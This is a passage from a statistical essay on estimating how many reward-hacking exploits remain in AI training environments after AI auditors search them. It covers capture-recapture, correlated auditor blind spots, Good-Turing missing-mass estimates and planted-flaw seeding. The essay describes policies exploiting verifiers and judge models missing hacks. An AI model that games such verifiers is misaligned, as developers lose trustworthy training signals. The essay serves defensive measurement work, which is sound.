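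The preference for the jackknife has held up fairly well. Ahrefors and colleagues found that most evaluations in the first decade or so recommended Mh with the jackknife. Wang and colleagues cite a later systematic review in which the jackknife and two of Chao's estimators were the most effective and most often studied.

Wang and colleagues also tried capture-recapture on the 218 crowdtesting jobs mentioned earlier, treating successive groups of reports as separate samples. In the second half of a job, the median error in the predicted number of bugs was below 3%. But by then the workers had usually reported most of the bugs they would find, and the true totals were again unknown.

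Kläs and colleagues consider the need for at least four inspectors the main practical obstacle to using the method. AI auditors make this requirement much easier to meet. Three attacker runs cost Rajan about $10 in model calls, so a developer could afford ten. But ten runs of one model may be less useful than ten human inspectors, because the runs may all miss the same exploits.

Two other gaps in the inspection research matter for exploits. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, point out that most studies had evaluated single estimates, although intervals are more informative. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, note that researchers had tested the models on documents with known numbers of defects, and argue that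 the models need testing on naturally occurring defects before developers rely on them. Exploits in a training environment are naturally occurring in this sense, and their true number is unknown.

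## How resemblance between auditors biases the overlap estimate

Even when two auditors work separately, their discoveries are not independent if both find the same exploits easy. The estimated total will then be too low, by an amount that can be calculated.

### The size of the bias

Suppose auditor A finds exploit *i* with probability pᵢ and auditor B finds it with probability qᵢ. Let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of these probabilities over all N exploits. On average, A finds Np̄ exploits, B finds Nq̄, and both find N times the average of pᵢqᵢ. That last average equals p̄q̄ + cov(p,q), where the covariance is positive if the exploits that are easy for A tend to be easy for B. Putting these numbers into the Lincoln-Petersen formula shows that the estimate tends to

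N / (1 + cov(p,q)/(p̄q̄)).

For example, suppose there are 100 exploits, of which 50 are easy for both auditors to find and 50 are hard. Each auditor has a 90% chance of finding each easy exploit and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each auditor finds about 50 exploits, and about 41 are on both lists (50 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.01). The covariance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, so the estimate is 100/(1 + 0.16/0.25), or about 61. The auditors have found 59 distinct exploits between them, so 41 remain, but the estimate implies that only 2 do.

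The formula works even when some exploits are harder to find than others, as long as the covariance between A's and B's detection probabilities is zero. For example, if A finds every exploit with the same probability, the estimate tends to the true total however much B's probability varies between exploits. In practice, positive covariance is common. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that it often causes underestimates in public health, where people on one list are more likely to appear on another.

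### Separate teams fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Voting works best if the programs fail on different inputs. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically that if some inputs are harder than others for everyone, even programs written by separate teams will fail together more often than they would by chance. The same reasoning applies to auditors, with a missed exploit corresponding to a program's failure on an input.

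In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115 if they had failed independently. Even among pairs of programs from different agent systems that both failed at least once, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs took the same geometrical shortcut, computing the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

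### How far the errors of language models correlate

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a benchmark of Colombian law, the figure was 87% (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies.

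These figures apply only loosely to audits, because an auditor who misses an exploit gives no wrong answer to compare. A closer comparison is whether models fail on the same items. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On unusual inputs, which are probably more like exploits, the share was 72%.

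The studies disagree about whether stronger models make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models do, even when they come from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated financial markets. But Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models had the most distinctive failures. The tasks and measures differed, so a developer cannot assume that either result applies to auditors.

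More direct evidence comes from models searching for ordinary bugs. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten models search 20 code repositories, then checked their findings against 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. Other models found only 5% of the bugs that one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, missed in each of nine runs, but 87% of those it found in all nine. If every bug of a given type had been equally easy to find, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%.

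The repeated runs also provide a test of the overlap estimate. A Luna run reported about 2,636 distinct findings on average, and another run also reported 57% of them. Lincoln-Petersen gives a total of about 4,600 findings from these figures, but ten runs produced 7,472. Both totals include some false reports. A model that treats all findings as equally easy to find does no better, even with data from all ten runs. It implies a total of 7,577, only about 100 more than those runs found, whereas the model that Paina and colleagues found to fit best implies about 275 new findings from an eleventh run alone.

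A smaller study of security-related defects gives a similar result. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) reports 24 audits of one software library, using two models and several sets of instructions. Three audits by the same model with the same full instructions found 25 distinct defects that were not already public. Ten of these appeared in all three audits, and the published counts imply that 7 appeared in two and 8 in one. The jackknife estimate is then 25 + 8 × 2/3, or about 30, but all 24 audits together found 51.

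*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents some evidence against shared blind spots. Models from three companies found most of the planted defects, and essentially the same ones as the original auditor. However, the test had only five defects in about 114 lines of text, so it provides little evidence about defects that are hard to find.

### When auditors have different specialities

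If the exploits that are easy for one auditor are hard for the other, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. Suppose there are 100 exploits, and A has a 90% chance of finding each one in the first half and a 10% chance in the second half, while B has the reverse. Each finds about 50 exploits, but only about 9 are on both lists. The estimate is then 50 × 50/9, or 278, which implies that 187 exploits remain when the true number is about 9. If neither auditor could find anything outside their own half, the lists would not overlap and the estimate would be undefined.

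Paina and colleagues found that AI models and maintainers concentrate on different bugs. The models reported more arithmetic and comparison errors, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle a supported kind of input. A Luna run found only 7.6% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, and this small overlap leads to an estimate of about 35,000 bugs in total, more than seven times the estimate from two Luna runs on the same repositories. False reports account for some of the difference. The size of the remaining error is unknown because nobody knows the true total.

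Specialists are useful for finding exploits, and a developer can still use their results in an estimate, for example by merging the two specialists' lists and comparing the merged list with a third auditor's. In the example, every exploit has a 91% chance of being on the merged list, so the comparison is unbiased no matter which exploits the third auditor finds easy. Real specialities will rarely balance this evenly, but merging should still reduce the bias.

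### Why the data cannot reveal the dependence

Two auditors divide the exploits into four groups: those that both found, those that only A found, those that only B found, and those that neither found. The usual measure of dependence is the *odds ratio*,

ω = (found by both × found by neither) / (found only by A × found only by B).

It equals 1 if the auditors are independent, and is larger if they tend to find and miss the same exploits. Rearranging gives

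found by neither = ω × (found only by A × found only by B) / (found by both).

The Lincoln-Petersen estimator sets ω to 1, but any other value would fit the three observed counts equally well. Distinguishing between values would require the number of exploits that neither auditor found, which is unknown.

With a third auditor, C, an analyst can count how many of the exploits C found were missed by both A and B, and calculate ω directly among C's finds. In Rajan's three runs on 49 tasks, this gives an odds ratio of about 6 if the finds were spread evenly over the runs. But this value applies to tasks that at least one run hacked, and A and B may be more or less alike on the exploits that C missed. Adding a thousand exploits that none of the auditors could ever find would not change any of the counts.

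### Using more varied auditors

The most obvious remedy is to use different models. Nogueira and colleagues measured how much majority voting among three programs improved reliability, as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. The share was 27% when all three programs came from the same model and 44% when they came from at least two models. Varying the prompt instead raised the share only from 41% to 44%.

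Instructions may matter more in audits than in programming. The model that found 25 defects in three audits for Momeu and Sen found 38 when its only guidance was a target number of findings. A shared list of hazards to look for made the audits more alike but did not raise the highest number of defects found in any single audit. Auditors who use the same checklist may therefore produce a misleadingly large overlap.

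Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest comparing the models' writing instead. They measured how much two models' responses to the same prompts had in common by compressing the texts together, then compared this with the models' shared errors on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the level of shared error expected by chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar averaged 0.086. A developer could use this method to choose auditors with little computation, but the auditors would still resemble each other to some extent.

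A varied group of auditors can find more issues than any one of them alone. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models audited AI benchmarks and between them matched 20 of 24 reference issues, while the best single model matched 13. But none of the five matched the other 4, so the overlap among their findings would give no direct evidence of those issues.

### Splitting exploits into classes

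If exploits fall into classes that differ in difficulty, an analyst can estimate the number in each class separately and add the results. The auditors then need to be independent only within each class. *drpop* (2021), a software package for such estimates, gives the example of hospital lists that are dependent overall but independent among patients in the same location.

In the example with 100 exploits, estimating the easy and hard halves separately would remove the bias. The average counts give 45 × 45/40.5 = 50 for the easy half and 5 × 5/0.5 = 50 for the hard half. But the method is least reliable for the hard exploits, which cause the bias. Their expected overlap is only 0.5, so about 60% of audits would have no overlap among them and no finite estimate.

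The analyst also needs to know which features make an exploit hard to find. The type of task or verifier might be a reasonable guess, but splitting by bug type would have left much of the dependence in place in Paina and colleagues' data. They sorted bugs into 33 types and found that Luna runs still resembled one another within a type. For the median type, a run's overlap with another run was 6.3 times its overlap with the maintainers' fixes.

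### Adding interaction terms

A *log-linear model* explicitly includes the dependence between auditors. With three auditors, there are eight patterns of finds, from "found by all three" to "found by none". The logarithm of the expected count for each pattern is the sum of a constant, a term for each auditor who found the exploit, and *interaction terms* for each pair who both found it and for all three if they all did. The model therefore has eight parameters, but the auditors can observe only seven counts because they can't count the exploits that none of them found.

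The same problem arises with any number of auditors. As Dulce Rubio and Kennedy explain in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024), K lists give 2ᴷ parameters and 2ᴷ − 1 observable patterns. The usual solution is to set the highest-order interaction to zero. For three auditors, this means assuming that the odds ratio between A and B is the same for the exploits that C found as for those that C missed. The estimate is then

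missed by all = (n_A × n_B × n_C × n_ABC) / (n_AB × n_AC × n_BC),

where n_A is the number that only A found, n_AB is the number that only A and B found, and so on.

Adding a third auditor of the same kind to the example with 100 exploits leaves about 36.5 undiscovered. Assuming independence gives less than 1. The log-linear formula gives exactly the right number, but this depends on the symmetry of the example. In the earlier environment with 17 easy exploits and 100 hard ones, three auditors miss about 86. The log-linear formula gives 117, and assuming independence gives 3. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy show that it is enough for two auditors to be independent among the exploits that all the others missed. Applying that assumption here gives 11, still far too low.

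The larger problem is sampling error. If the finds in Rajan's three runs were spread evenly, the log-linear formula gives about 9 more hackable tasks, compared with 4 from the jackknife. But an approximate 95% interval runs from less than 1 to more than 200, though only 14 tasks remain. Estimating the dependence uses nearly all the information in the data, so a developer would need many more finds or would have to assume that some of the pairwise interactions are also zero.

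### Assuming a range of dependence

The last remedy is to choose several plausible odds ratios and report the estimate for each. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) does this for an estimate that assumes two lists are independent. The table shows the results for the earlier example, in which A found 24 exploits, B found 18, and both found 9.

| Assumed odds ratio | Exploits missed by both | Estimated total |
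|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 40.5 |
| 1 (independent) | 15 | 48 |
| 2 | 30 | 63 |
| 5 | 75 | 108 |
| 20 | 300 | 333 |

These figures do not include sampling error. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) describes how to set bounds on the odds ratio and calculate an interval that allows for both dependence and sampling error.

Choosing the range of odds ratios is the hard part. Longer searches of similar material can help, because they show the minimum number of items that a pair of auditors missed. The 7,472 findings from ten Luna runs imply an odds ratio of at least 4 between two runs. The 51 defects that Momeu and Sen report imply an average odds ratio of at least 14 between two audits by the same model with full instructions. An odds ratio of 20 is therefore not extreme for repeated runs of one model, and the first example in this section has a ratio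 of about 21.

For such runs, the independent estimate is best read as a rough lower bound. An estimate of 15 remaining exploits gives the developer a good reason to keep searching, but a low estimate, such as 2, is little reason to stop.

### When shared blind spots matter less

Zhong and colleagues give a reason to worry less about exploits that every auditor misses. If the attacker and the policy come from the same generation of models, with similar training and abilities, the attacker is unlikely to miss exploits that the policy would find. By this argument, the overlap estimate may be far below the true total, but the policy would not use most of the exploits it leaves out.

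Their results give this some support. On Terminal-Bench, repairs based on a model's attacks cut the success rate of a stronger model's attacks from 39% to 17%, but cut the success rate of exploits proposed by people only from 50% to 39%. Zhong and colleagues say that some human discoveries need creative leaps that current models miss, and a policy in training would probably miss these too.

The argument depends on the attacker keeping up with the policy. Zhong and colleagues say that a developer who wants protection against later models must update the attacker periodically. An environment that seemed safe for one model may need a new audit before the developer uses it to train the next.

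The policy also makes many more attempts than the auditor, so even an auditor who resembles it perfectly can miss exploits that the policy will find. Suppose both have a 1 in 10,000 chance of using an exploit in each attempt. An auditor who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of missing it. A policy that makes 100,000 attempts would use it about ten times, even if it learned nothing.

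## The chance that the next episode meets an unseen exploit

Exploits that are very hard to find can make the total number of exploits impossible to estimate, but they usually have little effect on U, the chance that the next episode uses an exploit nobody has seen. Suppose an environment has 1,000 extra exploits, each of which the policy uses once in a billion episodes. We couldn't determine their number from a log of 2,000 episodes, but they add only 0.0001 percentage points to U, so we can leave them out and still estimate U almost correctly.

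*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that the usual estimator of U has an average squared error of at most about 0.618/n after n independent draws, regardless of how many classes there are or how rare they are. For 2,000 episodes, this means a typical error of at most 1.8 percentage points. Although this bound is loose when U is itself a fraction of a percent, no similar guarantee is possible for the number of exploits.

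### Counting the exploits seen once

The estimator dates from the Second World War, when the statistician I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on the German navy's Enigma code. *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire, 2000) retells Good's story. Operators picked three-letter sequences from a book, and some entries came up repeatedly, such as those at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the next sequence had already appeared. Good published the method in 1953.

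Suppose a fixed policy makes n independent episodes and uses exploit *i* in each with probability pᵢ. The exploit stays unseen throughout with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the average value of U after n episodes is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The policy uses exploit *i* exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because the single use could fall in any of the n episodes. Adding this up over all exploits gives the average number of singletons, f₁. Dividing by n gives

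average of f₁/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term. For a rare exploit this factor is almost 1, and common exploits add almost nothing to either sum. The *Good-Turing estimate* of U is therefore f₁/n, the number of singletons divided by the number of episodes.

The estimate also has a more intuitive justification. If a given episode had come last in the log, it would have revealed a new exploit only if its exploit appears in no other episode, which means that the exploit is a singleton. The estimate is the share of episodes that meet this condition.

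On average, f₁/n slightly overestimates U, because it estimates the value of U after n − 1 episodes rather than n. McAllester and Schapire show that the excess is at most 1/n, which is negligible for thousands of episodes but not for a few draws. For example, if each of Rajan's three runs is a draw, the 6 tasks hacked in only one run give an estimate of 6/3 = 2 newly hacked tasks in a fourth run. The jackknife estimate is about one.

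### Per episode or per hack

Suppose a log of 2,000 episodes contains 40 hacks that use 9 different exploits. Three exploits appear once, two appear twice, and the other four appear 4, 6, 9 and 14 times. The estimated chance that the next episode uses an unseen exploit is 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

Dividing by the number of hacks instead gives 3/40, or 7.5%, which is the chance that the next hack will be of a new kind. The two figures are consistent, because 2% of the episodes are hacks and 7.5% of 2% is 0.15%.

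The estimate per episode is the right one for forecasts. If the policy never changed, 100,000 more episodes would contain about 150 hacks through exploits missing from the log. The estimate per hack is a better guide to how thoroughly the log covers the exploits in use. If the same 2,000 episodes had contained only 3 hacks, each through a different exploit, the estimate per episode would still be 0.15%, but the estimate per hack would be 100%, because the log would have no repeats.

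The per-hack figure also becomes obsolete once the developer fixes the nine known exploits, because every later hack then uses a new exploit, even if hacks have become much rarer.

### From fuzzing to software users

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the estimator to *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer runs other software on many generated inputs. It treats each input as a caught animal, whose species is what the input makes the software do, such as the path it takes through the code. Good-Turing then estimates the chance that the next input will make the software do something new. A first crash would be something new, so this estimate also serves as an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one. Böhme tested the method on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate with more inputs.

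The limit can be very loose, because most new paths through a program are harmless. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, compared the limit with the real chance of triggering a new bug in four programs. The average error ranged from about 120 to more than 3,500 times the real chance. An auditor who counts exploits rather than every new behaviour avoids this problem.

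In either case, the estimate covers only flaws that the tester can recognize, as *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) points out. If a judge model always labels one kind of hack as honest work, that exploit will never appear in the log as a singleton, and the estimate will leave it out no matter how many episodes the auditor runs.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the same formula to people using software. They count each time a user encounters a defect as one draw, so the estimate is about the defects users will encounter rather than those a fuzzer will. In a training environment, the policy takes the place of the users.

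They call f₁/n an upper bound on the chance of meeting an unseen defect. This holds on average, as the derivation above shows, but a particular estimate can easily be too low. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples of 25 draws and 57% of samples of 50.

With 100 draws the share rose to 89%, but mainly because all 20 bugs had already appeared in about 89% of the samples, leaving nothing to underestimate. In the rest, at least one bug was still unseen, so U was at least 5%. Reaching that value would have taken five singletons, and the average number was 0.6. The supposed bound therefore failed in nearly every sample with an unseen bug. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and refer readers to published limits on its error.

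Their other main argument concerns defects hidden behind other defects. If a program crashes at sign-in, nobody can reach the bugs beyond it. Every user who would have met one of those bugs meets the crash first, so the hidden bugs cannot affect more users than the crash does. An upper limit on the chance of meeting the unseen crash therefore also applies to the chance of meeting any of the bugs behind it.

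This works while the defect in front is still undiscovered, but it does not cover what happens after developers repair a known defect and users go further. Exploits have the same problem, as in the earlier example where blocking an easy exploit raised the success rate of a harder one from 5% to 50%. In the log with 40 hacks, the worst case is that after the repairs, every episode that now uses a known exploit would find an unseen one. U would then rise from 0.15% to about 2%, even if no other episode changed. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas claim only that each estimate applies to the software as it stood when they made it, so a developer who has repaired a verifier needs a new sample.

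### Limits that hold with high probability

McAllester and Schapire give a bound that does hold in most samples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

U ≤ f₁/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n).

For 2,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the second term is 4.56 × √(4.09/2,000), or about 20.6 percentage points. The upper limit on U is then 20.8%, compared with an estimate of 0.15%. This limit is useless here, because a standard 95% upper limit on hacks of every kind, seen and unseen, is only 2.6% of episodes. Reducing the second term to 0.15 percentage points would take about 38 million episodes.

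The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every possible distribution, including those with huge numbers of rare classes. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) describes later improvements. One of them, by Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, uses the expected number of distinct outcomes, D, and implies

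U ≤ f₁/n + (√(6D ln(1/δ)) + ln(1/δ))/n.

The nine exploits and "no hack" make ten distinct outcomes in the log. Using 10 for D gives a limit of about 1.0%. The true expected number of distinct outcomes could be higher, but 20 would raise the limit only to 1.2%.

Ben-Hamou and colleagues also give the variance of the estimate's error as the expected value of f₁ + 2f₂, divided by n², where f₂ is the number of exploits seen exactly twice. With three singletons and two exploits seen twice, the standard error is √7/2,000, or 0.13 percentage points. The table compares the resulting limit with the others.

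| Method | 95% upper limit on U |
|---|---|
| Standard error, assuming a normal distribution | 0.37% |
| Ben-Hamou and colleagues, with D = 10 | 1.0% |
| Standard limit on hacks of every kind | 2.6% |
| McAllester and Schapire | 20.8% |

The first row is the least trustworthy because a normal distribution is a poor approximation with only three singletons. Its method also fails completely when no exploits were seen exactly once or twice, because the estimate and its standard error are then both zero. Yet an exploit that the policy uses on average once in 2,000 episodes has a 37% chance of not appearing in a log of that length. Lee and Böhme avoid estimates of zero by counting one singleton when there are none, which would give 0.05% here.

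### Logs with few hacks

One more singleton in the example would raise the estimate from 0.15% to 0.20%, and one fewer would lower it to 0.10%. Two papers from 2026 propose ways to make such estimates more dependable.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) moves the Good-Turing estimate towards 50%, and moves it further when singletons make up more of the data. The paper tests this method on samples of 25 to 1,000 draws. On artificial data, the method was about as accurate as Good-Turing for the missing mass, and its advantage over other methods was larger when estimating how many new classes would appear. For the example log, it raises the estimate from 0.15% to between 0.16% and 0.18%. Moving the estimate towards 50% seems an odd choice when almost every episode is honest.

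*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) focuses on samples of about ten draws, such as a log with ten hacks. With ten hacks, the Good-Turing estimate can only be a multiple of 10%, and it is 100% if all the hacks differ. SENECA's method starts with a guess at the missing mass. It scales down the observed frequencies to make room for that mass, which it divides equally among an estimated number of unseen classes. It then calculates the average missing mass for a new sample of the same size, and adjusts the guess until it matches this average.

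In McCabe and Huang's tests on ten-draw samples, this method beat several alternatives. For the 40 hacks in the example, assuming about two unseen exploits, it gives an estimate of 6.3% of hacks instead of 7.5%. The difference is much smaller than the sampling error, so an auditor with 40 hacks gains little from the extra work. Unlike Good-Turing, the method also requires the number of unseen exploits.

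### A worst case that needs only the number of exploits

*A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives a limit that uses N, the number of exploits at the start, and t, the number of episodes so far, but not the counts in the log. The limit assumes that the developer fixes each exploit as soon as it appears, without changing how often the policy uses the others.

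An exploit that the policy uses with probability λ per episode stays unseen for t episodes with probability of about e^(−λt). If it has appeared, the developer has repaired it and it adds nothing to the hack rate. On average it therefore adds

λe^(−λt).

This is small if λ is small, because the policy rarely uses the exploit. It is also small if λ is large, because the exploit has almost certainly appeared already. The derivative is (1 − λt)e^(−λt), which is zero at λ = 1/t, so no exploit can add more than 1/(e·t) on average. For N exploits, the average hack rate is at most

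N / (e·t).

With 30 exploits and 10,000 episodes, the limit is 30/(2.718 × 10,000) = 0.0011, or about one hack in 900 episodes. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) derives the same limit for separate tests by maximizing λ(1 − λ)ᵗ. Good-Turing uses singletons to estimate the sum of this expression over all exploits.

The least certain input to this limit is N, the total number of exploits. The log with 40 hacks gives an estimate of about 11, and so a limit of 0.2% after 2,000 episodes. If the environment really had 50 exploits, the limit would be 0.9%. Estimates of N are usually too low, so the limit will often be too low as well. But the limit is off only by the same factor as N, and even a rough guess at N can be useful after a long search.

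N must also be the number of exploits at the start, not the number left, because the limit averages over the chance that each exploit has already been found. That average no longer applies to an exploit known to be still undiscovered.

Like the Good-Turing estimate, the limit can fail in a particular case. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, consider a single fault with the worst possible rate, 1/t. It has a 37% chance of surviving, and the actual rate is then e times the limit. Chance matters less with many faults. If all 30 exploits had the worst rate, about 11 would survive on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6, and a result two standard deviations above the average would be a hack rate of 0.16%. (Bishop and Bloomfield's formula gives a smaller standard deviation, but the binomial distribution gives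 2.6.)

They also cover the case where the developer must see an exploit *d* times before fixing it. The limit then becomes Nd/(e·t), so with *d* = 3 it would rise from 0.11% to 0.33%. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derives a less pessimistic limit by assuming that failure rates follow a log-normal distribution. Nobody has measured whether the rates for exploits do.

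### When attempts depend on one another

These formulas assume that every episode is an independent draw from the same distribution. Repeated attempts at one task break this assumption. Suppose the 2,000 episodes are eight attempts at each of 250 tasks chosen at random from a larger set. An exploit that works on only one task might appear six times in that task's group, so it would not count as a singleton, even though the next task could easily have its own new exploit.

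The auditor can treat each group of eight as one draw, and count an exploit as a singleton if it appears in only one group. But one group can then reveal several new exploits at once, which can badly distort the Good-Turing estimate. Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program in which the 100th run enters a rarely visited part of the code. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton, which gives an estimate of 3/100. In random fuzzing of eight real programs, this method reduced the median error by about four fifths.

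Suppose that, across the 250 tasks, five exploits each appear in only one group, and two of them share a group. The next task should then reveal 5/250 = 0.02 new exploits on average. The chance that it reveals at least one is 4/250, or 1.6%, because the five exploits fall in four groups.

A search that learns from its results causes a more serious problem. Many fuzzers save any input that reaches new code and use it to generate further inputs, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises as the search goes on. Böhme's 2018 tests used a fuzzer of this kind and seemed to show that the estimates still worked. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for independent draws greatly underestimate the risk in such searches. An engineer who relied on them might stop the search orders of magnitude too early.

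Estimators designed for adaptive fuzzing are not yet a good substitute. Lee and Böhme tested two existing ones. The first gave estimates at least 100 times too low on every program. The second, which averages separate estimates for each saved input, was typically 10 to 100 times too high. Their correction to the second reduced the error, but the corrected estimates were still about 30 times too high on average.

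An AI auditor that keeps notes can distort the estimate in either direction. If it keeps reusing an exploit that works, it will produce many repeats and few singletons, and the estimate per hack will be too low. If it is told to avoid exploits it has already found, every exploit will be a singleton, and the estimate will be 100% of hacks. That is correct for the auditor's own next hack but uninformative about a policy that is free to repeat exploits. A policy in training also adapts, so a log from early in a run describes a policy that no longer exists.

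A developer can still use an adaptive auditor to find exploits and then estimate U from a separate sample of independent episodes, run by a fixed copy of the policy on randomly chosen tasks. If 4 of 1,000 episodes use an exploit missing from the auditor's list, the estimate of U for that list is 0.4%, with a standard 95% interval of 0.1% to 1.0%. This estimate is an ordinary proportion, so it does not depend on how the auditor searched or on the number of singletons.

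## Planting known flaws to measure what an audit misses

Planting known flaws, which software engineers call *error seeding* or *fault seeding*, can reveal a blind spot that all the auditors share, because the developer knows what they should have found. Neither the overlap between the auditors' lists nor the number of singletons will reveal a shared blind spot.

### Scaling up from the planted flaws

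H. D. Mills proposed the method for software in 1972, and *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, worked out much of the statistics. Suppose a developer plants S flaws, and the audit finds s of them along with n natural exploits. If the audit finds the same share of both kinds, the environment started with about

n × S/s

natural exploits. For example, if the audit finds 15 of 20 planted flaws and 12 natural exploits, its sensitivity is about 75%. The estimated total is 12 × 20/15 = 16 natural exploits, so about 4 remain.

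Planting flaws uses the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, with the developer's list of planted flaws in place of a second auditor's list. The audit found 27 flaws, the developer planted 20, and 15 are on both lists. The estimated total is 27 × 20/15 = 36 flaws, and subtracting the 20 planted ones leaves 16 that were already there. This method needs only one auditor. Matching is also easier than with two auditors' descriptions, because the developer knows which flaws were planted.

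Twenty planted flaws give only a rough measure of sensitivity. The exact 95% interval for 15 out of 20 runs from about 51% to 91%, which puts the total number of natural exploits between 13 and 24. The number of natural finds is also subject to chance. If the auditor is equally likely to find any flaw, the 27 finds are a random sample from a pool of 20 planted flaws and an unknown number of natural ones. An exact calculation then gives a 95% interval of 12 to 28 natural exploits, so the audit may have missed anywhere from none to 16 of them.

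More planted flaws narrow the interval only up to a point. With N natural exploits and a sensitivity of p, the standard error of the estimated total is roughly

N × √((1 − p)/p × (1/N + 1/S)).

With 16 natural exploits and a sensitivity of 75%, the standard error of the estimated number of natural exploits is 3.1 with 20 planted flaws and 2.5 with 80. Planting more flaws cannot reduce it below 2.3, because the number of natural exploits the auditor finds would still vary by chance. Averaging over several auditors can help more. In one example from the 1977 report, a program has 270 errors, and averaging over three debuggers cuts the standard error from 60 to 35. Averaging over repeated runs of one AI model would help less, because the runs tend to miss the same exploits.

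An audit that finds every planted flaw may still miss natural exploits. An auditor with a sensitivity of 86% would find all 20 planted flaws in about 5% of audits, so a perfect score shows, with 95% confidence, only that the sensitivity is at least 86%. To show with the same confidence that it is at least 95%, the auditor would have to find all of 59 planted flaws. These figures assume that each planted flaw is an independent test. Twenty copies of one flaw are closer to a single test, because an auditor who can spot one will probably spot most of the others.

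### Planting the right mix

The planted flaws can differ in how hard they are to find. The 1977 report shows that the formula still works if the planted flaws include the same proportions of easy, medium and hard ones as the natural flaws. The table follows the report's example.

| Difficulty | Planted | Planted and found | Natural | Natural and found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 24 | 1,140 | 456 |
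| Medium | 30 | 5 | 570 | 95 |
| Hard | 10 | 0 | 190 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 29 | 1,900 | 551 |

The estimate is 551 × 100/29 = 1,900, which is exactly right even though the debugger found no hard flaws, planted or natural. If all 100 planted flaws had been easy, the debugger would have found about 40. The estimate would have been 551 × 100/40, or about 1,380, which is too low by more than 500 natural errors.

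A developer rarely knows the mix of easy and hard natural flaws, but doesn't need to if they estimate each class separately. Suppose half of the 20 planted flaws in the first example were easy and half were hard, and the auditor found all 10 easy ones and 5 of the hard ones. If 9 of the 12 natural flaws the auditor found were easy, the estimated total is 9 + 3 × 2 = 15. If only 3 were easy, it is 3 + 9 × 2 = 21. The pooled estimate is 16 in both cases.

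A class in which the auditor finds none of the planted flaws gives no estimate at all, but it identifies a blind spot.

### Whether planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones

The estimate of how many exploits remain is very sensitive to any difference in difficulty between planted and natural flaws. The seeding formula gives this estimate as n × (S − s)/s, which is the number of natural exploits found divided by the auditor's odds of finding a planted flaw. In the first example, the odds are 15 to 5, or 3, so the estimate is 12/3 = 4. If the odds for natural exploits were half as high, at 1.5, the true number left would be 12/1.5 = 8.

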